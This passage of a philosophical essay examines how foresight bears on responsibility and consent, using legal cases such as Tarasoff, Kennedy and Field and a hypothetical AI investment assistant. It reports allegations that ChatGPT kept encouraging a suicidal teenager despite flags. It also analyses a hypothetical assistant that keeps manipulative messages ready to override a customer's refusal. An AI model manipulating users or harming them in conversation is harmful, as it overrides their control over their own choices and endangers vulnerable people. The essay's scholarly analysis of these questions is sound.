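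A trial judge dismissed the parents' claim, but the Supreme Court of California allowed them to pursue part of it. Traditionally, people have no legal duty to control what someone else does, or to warn the likely victim, even if they can foresee the harm. The main exception is for people with a "special relationship" to the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that treating a patient creates one. A therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone, or who should have concluded this by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

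Moore had told the campus police about the danger, but they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. The court didn't decide whether foresight alone could ever create a duty.

### How good the forecast has to be

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists predict violence too often and are wrong more often than they are right. The court replied that unreliable forecasts can still justify a warning. Suppose therapists judge 100 patients dangerous, and 30 of them would attack someone. Locking up all 100 would deprive 70 harmless people of their liberty, while warning the possible victims would mean 70 unnecessary warnings. The court called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved.

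Warnings can also make violence harder to foresee and prevent, because patients who expect their therapist to report them may stop talking about their violent thoughts. The court accepted that patients carry out few of their threats, and said therapists should break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to making therapists liable for predictions they should have made, since nobody knows how to make such predictions reliably. His objection is serious, but a duty that applied only to actual predictions would give a therapist a reason not to ask questions and a company a reason not to run the program.

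California's legislature largely adopted Mosk's position. Since 1985, a therapist there can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Some other American states allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

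### Did the forecast excuse Poddar?

A jury found Poddar sane and convicted him of second-degree murder, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in *People v. Poddar* (1974). Three psychiatrists and a psychologist had testified that he had paranoid schizophrenia and could not have acted with the malice that murder requires, while a court-appointed psychiatrist disagreed. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had not fully explained to the jury how Poddar's illness could affect their verdict. The state never retried Poddar, and he returned to India after his release.

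The courts never finally settled how responsible Poddar was. The reversal came because the court wanted the jury to consider whether his illness had left him unaware of his duty to obey the law, or unable to act on it. These questions are close to Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising reasons and acting on them. Moore's forecast played no part in the reversal, and the answers would have been the same without it.

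### When another person's choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else normally breaks the chain of causation between a person's act and a later harm. Suppose a man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

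In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this principle to a man who supplied heroin. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), the victim wanted something to help him sleep, and Kennedy told him to take care that he didn't go to sleep permanently. Kennedy prepared the syringe, and the victim injected himself and died. The Lords held that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter if a "fully informed and responsible adult" freely injects the drug.

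Kennedy clearly knew that the drug could kill and that the victim wanted to take it. The Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who said that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause them to do it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. An unspoken forecast doesn't even make the choice more likely.

The rule goes too far as a general account of causes, since advice can help cause a choice. But it makes better sense as an answer to the narrower question of whom the criminal law should hold responsible for an act. Foreseeability would be a poor test for that. If responsibility for an act passed partly to anyone who could foresee it, the most reliable people would be the least responsible for what they do, and Luther's friends would deserve some of the credit for his refusal at Worms.

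A person can have a duty to guard against someone else's free choice, so Kennedy's case need not conflict with *Tarasoff*, even though Poddar's act was deliberate too. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator who was alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the client's jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. He was liable for carelessness, not theft, and the thief was still responsible for stealing.

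Legislatures can also create such duties. An English statute makes it a crime to cause *or allow* serious physical harm to a vulnerable adult in one's household. In *R v Sheikh and others* (2026), four members of a family had been convicted of this offence, but a lower court quashed their convictions because the act that caused the harm was too different from an earlier injury that they should have foreseen. Solicitors Journal's *R v Sheikh* reports that the UK Supreme Court thought this too narrow and restored the convictions. So a person can be guilty of allowing harm even if they could not have predicted exactly how it would happen.

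### A supplier who wants the harm to happen

Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, who changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died in October 2015 after taking whisky and a sedative. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. It must have decided that Field, intending Farquhar to die, either gave him drink or drugs in person or smothered him.

The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him, so on this view he didn't understand what he was really doing.

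The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison and quashed the conviction in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). The swimmer goes into the water because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he was counting on Field's help. He often drank whisky and knew he was drinking it. Field's secret wish for him to die therefore didn't make the decision to drink any less free, deliberate or informed. The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed later that year, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

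Field still faces a new trial. If prosecutors can prove that he secretly gave Farquhar the sedative, then Farquhar didn't know how dangerous the whisky was. The Court of Appeal said this would be a straightforward case of murder.

If the whisky was freely drunk, Field might not be a murderer, which many people will find hard to accept. But the rule determines only whether he caused the death. Someone who spends months hoping and planning for another person to die deserves severe blame even if the plan didn't cause the death.

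The rule is harder to apply when the defendant gave the victim a reason for the choice. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain, and he later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge held that his choice broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and some legal scholars think this departed from *Kennedy*. Whoever is right about the law, the case differs from one of mere prediction because the attacker gave the man his reason for wanting to die.

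### Is there a fixed amount of responsibility?

Holding Moore more responsible does not require holding Poddar less responsible, because the total amount of blame is not fixed. Compensation, by contrast, does have a fixed total. If a victim is due $100,000 and one defendant pays $30,000, the others owe only $70,000, because the victim should receive the money only once.

Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that someone who brings about a harm with other people can be just as responsible for it as if they had acted alone. In *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021), Alex Kaiserman named the mistake of assuming that one person's responsibility must reduce another's. He argues that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on facts about that person, the outcome and how the two are connected, not on how responsible anyone else is.

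The pie picture has absurd results when applied to foresight. It implies that Poddar could have made himself less guilty by telling ten more people about his plan, as long as they did nothing. If it turned out years later that all ten had good excuses for doing nothing, he would become guiltier again.

Another person's involvement often reduces blame. We blame a soldier less for shooting a prisoner on an officer's orders than for doing it on his own initiative, because the orders put pressure on him or gave him some reason to think the shooting was lawful. If the officer had only predicted the shooting and said nothing, the soldier would have no such excuse.

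A different objection is that responsibility depends on how much a person contributes. If ten people push a car off a cliff, perhaps each is responsible for only a tenth of the damage. Zimmerman would deny this, but even if it is right, it doesn't reduce the chooser's responsibility here. A person who watches from a window and knows what is about to happen doesn't help push the car, so each pusher's share stays the same.

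### How foresight affects blame in experiments

In *Judgments of Cause and Blame* (2008), the psychologists David Lagnado and Shelley Channon gave people stories in which a chain of events led to a bad outcome, and asked them to rate key events for cause and blame. The first experiment varied whether an event was an intentional action, an unintentional action or a physical event, and whether it came early or late in the chain. People rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than the others, and gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones.

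The second experiment also varied how foreseeable the outcome was. People rated an action as more of a cause, and its agent as more to blame, when the outcome was highly foreseeable. The causal ratings are surprising, because an action doesn't have more effect when its result is easier to foresee. Lagnado and Channon thought the results fitted the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that people who want to blame someone tend to exaggerate that person's causal role. If so, calling someone who foresaw a harm and said nothing "the cause" of it may just be a way of blaming them.

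These experiments were about people who could foresee the results of *their own* actions, so they don't show whether Moore's foresight would make people blame Poddar less. The studies of Jill and the brain scanner are more relevant, since most people held her responsible for a vote that scientists had foreseen, but the scientists had done nothing wrong. A direct test would vary whether a therapist foresaw a killing and have people rate the killer's blame on its own scale. Asking them to divide 100 points between the killer and the therapist would not work, because any points given to the therapist would automatically lower the killer's score.

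### Warning signs at AI companies

An AI company can learn of a user's violent thoughts without having a therapist's training or knowing the user. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that its automated systems and human reviewers had flagged for violent content. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account didn't meet its threshold of credible or imminent planning. The following February, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its new rules.

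Moore had allegedly concluded that his patient was dangerous, while OpenAI had decided that the evidence was insufficient. The complaint against the company is therefore mainly that it *should* have foreseen the danger, which is the kind of liability Mosk opposed. A company with hundreds of millions of users also faces far more false alarms. If it flagged 10,000 accounts and five belonged to future attackers, reporting all of them would give the police the names of 9,995 harmless people. It could reasonably require stronger evidence before reporting someone than a therapist who only has to telephone one possible victim.

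Banning the account took little effort, but it didn't protect anyone outside ChatGPT, and the attacker opened a second account. Poddar had stopped seeing his psychologist before the killing. In both cases, the party that had noticed the danger lost track of the person. None of this makes the attacker any less responsible for the shooting.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that ChatGPT nevertheless continued the conversations and encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November response, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

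*Kennedy* would be a poor guide here, because the Lords limited their rule to informed adults of sound mind and made exceptions for the young and the vulnerable. ChatGPT also took part in the conversations. The parents allege that it helped to bring about their son's death, and that OpenAI could have foreseen the death and failed to prevent it.

### Foreseeing that Mara will regret her yes

Suppose that within a year of signing up, 80 percent of customers with records like Mara's regret it, mostly because the assistant's constant trading makes them anxious. Three people learn this before she agrees to sign up.

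A researcher with only anonymous records can see that customer 4,071 will probably regret agreeing, but she can't find out who that customer is. She can't prevent the choice, so she can't be to blame for failing to prevent it.

Another is a former employee of the company, who hears Mara discussing the offer on a train. He could warn her in one sentence, but the law would not normally require him to, because he has no special relationship with her or the company. He may still deserve some moral blame for keeping quiet, since a warning would involve almost no effort or risk. But his silence, like the researcher's, doesn't affect whether the company has her permission.

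The third person runs the company, which will earn fees if Mara agrees. The fees give the company a reason to keep quiet, and people may fairly blame it more for profiting from a mistake it foresaw. But they don't make her choice the company's act, just as Field's expected inheritance didn't make Farquhar's drinking Field's act. A stronger reason to think the company owes Mara a warning is that it is asking her to trust it with her savings. *Tarasoff* was about violence, but a client who hands over her money also depends on someone who knows more than she does.

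Mara's regret would not by itself make her consent invalid. Someone who regrets a haircut still consented to it. The information behind the forecast matters more. If most customers like her come to dislike the constant trading, she would want to know that about the service, and hiding it could mean that her consent wasn't properly informed. This would be true even if the company had never made a forecast about her. But if the program predicts regret only because Mara regrets nearly every decision she makes, including the good ones, the company isn't hiding anything about its service by keeping the forecast from her.

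The company's position would be much worse if it had promised to tell customers when the service didn't suit them. Mara might then agree without looking into the trading herself, because she was counting on the warning. She would be in the same position as the weak swimmer, and it would be hard to blame her for not checking.

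## The same consent watched, foreseen and open to redirection: how the cases compare

The predictors in these cases range from a God who cannot be mistaken to a therapist who fears an outcome but is unsure of it. The table compares these cases with the four versions of Mara's choice. The last three columns show the verdict that seems best supported, or mark it as disputed.

| Predictor | How sure is the forecast? | Can the predictor change the choice? | Does it use the forecast? | Does the chooser know of the forecast or power? | Is the chooser responsible? | Is the chooser under its power? | Is the consent valid? |
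|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| God with foreknowledge only | Cannot be wrong | Not by using the foreknowledge | No | Believers do | Disputed | Not because of the foreknowledge | None at stake |
| Molina's God | Cannot be wrong | Yes, through circumstances | Yes | Believers do | Disputed | Yes | By ordinary standards, yes |
| Newcomb's predictor | Almost always right | No | Yes, to fill the box | Yes | Yes | Only over the prize | None at stake |
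| Black | Depends on the sign | Yes | Yes, to decide whether to act | No | Frankfurt says yes | Yes | None at stake |
| Luther's friends | Very likely right | No | No | Perhaps | On most views, yes | No | None at stake |
| Jill's scientists, if they only predict | Always right | No | No | Yes | Most people say yes | No | None at stake |
| Kindly master or friendly superintelligence | Needs none | Yes | No | Usually | Yes | Yes | Not if fear produced it |
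| Poddar's therapist | Uncertain | Perhaps | Yes, to alert the police | Unclear | The forecast is no excuse | Very little | None at stake |
| Mara's assistant, watched | No forecast | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mara's assistant, foreseen | Often right | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mara's assistant, redirection | Often right | Yes | Yes, to decide whether to act | No | Yes | Yes | Voluntary, but perhaps not informed |
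| Mara's assistant, selection | Often right | Only through timing | Yes, to choose the moment | No | Yes | To some extent | Probably |

Greater accuracy doesn't by itself change any verdict in the table, unless the forecast could not have been wrong. The foreseen and redirection versions differ mainly in whether the company could change Mara's answer, so comparing them is a good test of whether unused power makes consent less free.

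### The argument from identical histories

Carolina Sartorio compares two stories about Frank, who shoots a man called Furt for his own reasons. In one, a neuroscientist monitors Frank's brain, ready to step in as Black would, and in the other there is no neuroscientist. As Kaiserman and Kodsi explain in *Review of Carolina Sartorio's Causation and Free Will* (2018), Sartorio holds that two acts can differ in freedom only if their causes differ in a relevant way. The neuroscientist caused nothing, so Frank is equally free in both stories.

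The same argument applies to Mara:

1. How free a consent is depends only on how it actually came about.
2. Mara's yes came about in the same way in the watched, foreseen and redirection versions.
3. So her yes is equally free in all three.

"Free" here covers the control that responsibility requires and the voluntariness that valid consent requires. The argument leaves out the selection version, because in that version the forecast helped determine when she was asked. To make the redirection version as worrying as possible, suppose its forecasts are always right and its messages always work.

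### Did her yes come about in the same way?

Each evening, Mara read about the fees, remembered her past mistakes and agreed. The forecast and the unsent messages stayed in a computer and had no effect on her thinking.

She would have agreed even if the company had sent the messages, so its decision to leave her alone affected only whether she agreed without its influence. This answers the objection that the result depended on the company's will as well as hers, because the company had a forecast and a plan for changing her mind and decided to let her choice stand.

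Suppose instead that a rival company could have blocked her agreement but let it through. Her consent would then depend on the rival's restraint, as well as on the restraint of anyone who could have cut off her electricity that evening. It depends on the people who could have cut off her electricity in the watched version too, so depending on someone else's restraint can't be enough to make her consent less free.

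Sartorio discusses a harder case about omissions. A witness sees a man being robbed and beaten and, out of fear and laziness, decides not to call the police. In one version she could easily have called, and in the other the phone lines are down, though she doesn't know it. Her failure to call seems free only in the first version, even though she thinks the same things in both.

Sartorio answers that the causes were different. Fear and laziness caused the witness's failure to call when the lines were working, but only her failure to *try* when they were down. This saves the first premise but makes the second harder to establish. Showing that Mara had the same thoughts each evening is no longer enough, because something outside her might have changed what those thoughts caused.

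The unsent messages do resemble the broken phone lines in that Mara could not have ended the evening without agreeing, just as the witness could not have reached the police. So perhaps she is responsible for deciding to agree but not for the company getting her agreement, which would have happened anyway. Even so, the witness freely decided not to call, whether or not the lines were working, and the argument about Mara concerns her decision.

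Kaiserman and Kodsi ask why Frank's reasons should count as causes of the shooting if the witness's fear doesn't count as a cause of her failure to call. Sartorio's answer uses a test, that something is a cause of an effect only if its absence would not have caused the same effect. Applied to Mara's dislike of managing her savings, the test runs into trouble:

1. If she had not had this dislike, the system would have forecast a no.
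2. That forecast would have caused the system to send its messages.
3. The messages would have caused her to agree.
4. If a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect, the absence of her dislike would have caused her to agree.
5. So, by the test, her dislike did not cause her to agree.

This is hard to accept, because the dislike was one of her main reasons. Sartorio rejects step 4. Suppose someone switches a train from the right-hand track to the left-hand one, but the tracks rejoin and the train kills a person tied up further on. The switch caused the train to take the left-hand track, but it doesn't seem to have caused the death.

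Kaiserman and Kodsi reply that the switch does seem to cause the death if the right-hand track was so bad that the train might never have got through. Frank's case is similar if he agonised for hours and nearly decided not to shoot, because the neuroscientist would then have been a more reliable route to the same result. In that case, if Frank had had no reasons to shoot, that lack would seem to be a cause of the shooting, because it would have made the neuroscientist act.

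But they also point out that Frank seems just as free in this case, which is a problem for Sartorio's test. *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom* (2018) raises a related doubt about whether Sartorio's account of responding to reasons fits Frankfurt's examples at all. Frank's apparent freedom is much less of a problem for the second premise. Lee Harvey Oswald's shot caused John F. Kennedy's death even if a second gunman would have fired had Oswald decided not to. In the same way, Mara's reasons produced her yes, even though the messages would have produced a yes without those reasons.

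But the relevant history may go back much further than one evening. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes someone whose family punished them whenever they wanted something for their own enjoyment. As an adult, they offer you an ornament because of the self-denying preferences they learned, which they fully endorse. Taking the ornament still seems wrong, though perhaps less wrong than taking it without an offer. So if the company had sent Mara its messages about earlier requests, and those messages had taught her that refusing was not worth the trouble, the second premise would be false.

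### Does only the actual history matter?

The first premise is more controversial. *Free Will and Open Alternatives* (2018) argues against Sartorio that freedom depends partly on the ability to choose or act otherwise. On that view, two choices with the same causes could differ in freedom because only one person had an alternative. The long debate about Jones and Black has not settled whether freedom depends on this ability.

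The philosopher Neil Levy raises a different objection in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, which discusses interveners who stand ready to help. Suppose Mara freezes whenever she tries to turn a salesperson down, but a friend's program will steady her if it detects that she is trying. It seems she can now refuse, even on evenings when the program does nothing. If a helper can give someone an ability without acting, we can't assume that an opponent has to act to take one away.

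*Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* replies that Levy's argument defeats only one of two ways to use Frankfurt's cases against the principle of alternative possibilities. Frankfurt could also accept part of Levy's point, since he thinks that Black takes away Jones's ability to do otherwise. Levy's argument threatens the first premise only if responsibility requires the lost ability. Mara doesn't seem to lose her understanding of the fees, or her readiness to act on it, just because a company has prepared some messages.

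Perhaps freedom is a good that has to be secure. Pettit argues in his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, and again in *Restating the claims*, that love, honesty and respect require people to behave well in other possible situations too. A man who tells his wife the truth only because no lie would be useful today isn't honest with her. Similarly, a company that leaves Mara alone only because she is about to say yes doesn't respect her choice.

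List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, define freedom itself as the secure absence of constraints on what a person does. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) explains that they sort theories of freedom by two questions: whether the absence of constraints has to be secure, and whether morally justified constraints count as limits on freedom. They answer yes to both. A slave whose master is unlikely to interfere is therefore still unfree, and so is a prisoner whom a court has justly sent to jail. On this view, Mara is not free to refuse in the redirection version.

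Carter and Shnayderman object that this definition makes everyone unfree. A man can take a nap only because his wife doesn't decide to stab him, and a pedestrian can cross the road only because drivers don't decide to run her over. Pettit can answer that the wife and the drivers could not do this with impunity. List and Valentini can't give this answer, because on their view a constraint counts whether or not the person imposing it would be punished. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, also concludes that freedom as independence is impossible, though he thinks republican freedom might be possible.

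Even if this kind of freedom is possible, lacking it need not make Mara's yes any less her own. If a habitual liar tells you the correct time, you can't rely on his honesty, but what he said is still true. Similarly, Mara doesn't have the company's respect, but she has made up her own mind. Pettit's point about secure goods is a good reason to criticise how the company treats her, but it doesn't show that her decision was less voluntary.

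The argument from identical histories has a limit, because valid consent requires more than a voluntary decision. Suppose two people buy the same model of car after exactly the same deliberation, but one of the sellers has hidden a cracked engine. The buyer of that car lacked information that the seller owed her.

Mara may be in a similar position. Anyone deciding whether to hand over their savings would want to know that the company keeps manipulative messages ready for customers who hesitate. If the company had a duty to tell her, her consent may be defective in the redirection version, even though she gave it as voluntarily and is as responsible for it as in the other two versions.

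### What an observer can learn from her yes

Mara's husband, or a court, may have only a record that she agreed. Suppose that she would agree unaided in 80 percent of cases and that the system successfully redirects her in the rest. She then says yes every time. Out of 100 cases, 80 yeses are her own and the messages produce 20, so the chance that a given yes was her own is:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

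The observer could have given the same figure before she answered, so he has learned nothing from her yes. In the watched version, the same yes would have shown that she agreed unaided, because otherwise she would have said no. The next table shows what happens if the messages are less effective.

| How often the messages work | Cases that end in a yes | Chance that a given yes was her own |
|---|---|---|
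| Never | 80% | 100% |
| Half the time | 90% | 89% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

The 80 percent measures what the observer knows, not how free each yes is. If the system sent no messages, the yes was entirely her own, and the company's records could show this. If someone later disputes the agreement, it seems fair to expect the company to produce those records, because its system made her answer uninformative.

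If the company regularly asks for permission, it has probably also redirected her before. Over ten such requests, if her answers don't depend on one another, the chance that it never has to intervene is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Its earlier messages may therefore have influenced her even when she says yes without receiving new ones.

### How Frankfurt and Pettit can both be right

Frankfurt thinks that Jones is just as responsible for his act if Black could intervene but doesn't, while Pettit thinks that someone with such power makes other people less free. These claims are compatible because Frankfurt judges responsibility by what explains Jones's act, and Pettit judges domination by what Black could do to him.

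The two answers can also change separately. Suppose the company permanently loses its power to send the messages an hour before Mara answers. Pettit would say she has become freer, but her reasons haven't changed, and Frankfurt would consider her as responsible as before. Now suppose there were never any messages, but she agrees while confused by a high fever. She is much less responsible, although nobody has gained any power over her.

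In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit says that traditional republicans were mainly concerned with whether a person was free, rather than whether a choice was. So Mara can make a free choice, in Frankfurt's sense, without being a free person in her dealings with the company. Pettit also applies his idea to single choices, such as an employee's choice to speak out when her boss could fire her for it. Even then, he and Frankfurt can both accept that she is responsible for what she says and that her boss has power over her.

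People still disagree about whether this power affects her consent. Being under someone's power can't always invalidate consent. If it did, an employee whose boss could fire her at will could never validly accept a lift home from him, even if she was glad of it.

Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, gives a more plausible condition. A person's consent is invalid if she thinks she would or might suffer a penalty for refusing, the penalty would wrong her, and this thought causes her to consent. The penalty doesn't have to be real. Someone who dances because another person is pointing a gun at them is just as coerced if the gun turns out to be empty. Mara knows nothing about the messages, so they can't make her consent invalid in this way. Her consent could still be invalid for another reason, because Dougherty doesn't claim this is the only way consent can fail.

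Dougherty also doesn't think that validity depends on whether the person receiving consent has behaved well. In one example, Ally lends a new roommate, Leo, a bread machine, but only because refusing a similar request once led to bullying. Leo has done nothing wrong but still doesn't have valid consent. Mara's company was prepared to wrong her, but it does have valid consent, because its willingness to wrong her had nothing to do with why she agreed.

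The best reply is that consent is supposed to give people control. Dougherty quotes the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who says, in discussing a different problem, that a person's rights over her body are meant to give her control over it. If the company would have got Mara's permission whatever she thought of the offer, she had little control over whether it did.

Suppose election officials would have falsified the count if their candidate had lost. He wins, so they count honestly. He really did get the most votes, but many people would still want a new election, because an election is supposed to let either side win. Someone might argue likewise that Mara's consent permits nothing because a refusal would not have stood.

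But the officials' plan doesn't make anyone's vote less their own. It gives people a reason to distrust the officials and perhaps to repeat the election under better supervision. Mara's case seems similar. Her yes can authorise the trading if she had the information she was owed, but she still has a serious complaint because the company would not have accepted a refusal. Someone who thinks that permission requires a real chance to refuse will disagree, and Frankfurt's argument about responsibility doesn't show that they are wrong.

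### Would telling Mara make a difference?

Suppose in the foreseen version the assistant tells Mara, before she answers, that it has forecast a yes. This might change her answer, as supposed predictions did in Naito and Shirado's experiments. If it does, her decision came about differently, and we have to judge it separately. But the forecast attaches no penalty to refusing. If she agrees for the same reasons as before, hearing the forecast doesn't make her less responsible or her consent less valid, and it doesn't give the company the power to override a refusal.

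In the redirection version, telling her about the messages could make more difference, depending on why she then agrees. She might agree because the fees are low and not care about the messages. In a similar example from Dougherty, you have invited your father to stay, and he threatens to destroy your childhood possessions if you change your mind. The threat upsets you, but you still want him to come for your own reasons, so your consent is valid.

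Mara might instead agree to avoid an evening of messages designed to frighten her. If sending them would wrong her, her consent is invalid by Dougherty's principle. Or she might agree because she expects the messages to work eventually and sees no point in refusing. Dougherty leaves open how to treat consent given because refusing seems futile, but suggests that the person's beliefs matter there too. Such consent seems no better than consent given to avoid a penalty, since in both cases she agrees only because of what the company would do if she refused.

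So telling Mara about the messages could invalidate consent that would otherwise have been valid. This isn't a good argument for secrecy, because the company would still have the same power over her and would be hiding something she would want to know.

Disclosure matters more to Kolodny's complaint about inferiority, which depends on the weaker person's awareness, than to Pettit's complaint about power. Suppose one man owned the system and Mara, once told about it, felt grateful to him for leaving her alone. On Kolodny's view, telling her helped to make her his inferior, while on Pettit's view he dominated her even before she knew.

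Disclosing the messages reduces the company's power only if it helps her resist them. If knowing about the messages made them work only half the time, 90 percent of cases would end in a yes instead of 100 percent, and an observer could again learn something from a yes. Letting her switch the messages off for good would reduce that power more, because she could then refuse without having to resist them.

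Finding out a month later can't change how Mara came to agree, and her feelings about it don't settle whether her consent was valid. Dougherty describes an athlete who takes a steroids test only because the coach would otherwise drop them from the team, and who wrongly believes the coach has no right to do this. The consent is valid, even though the athlete thinks it isn't. Mara could also be mistaken, whether she thinks her consent was valid or invalid. But if the company has switched off the messages and explained what they were for, it can ask her again.
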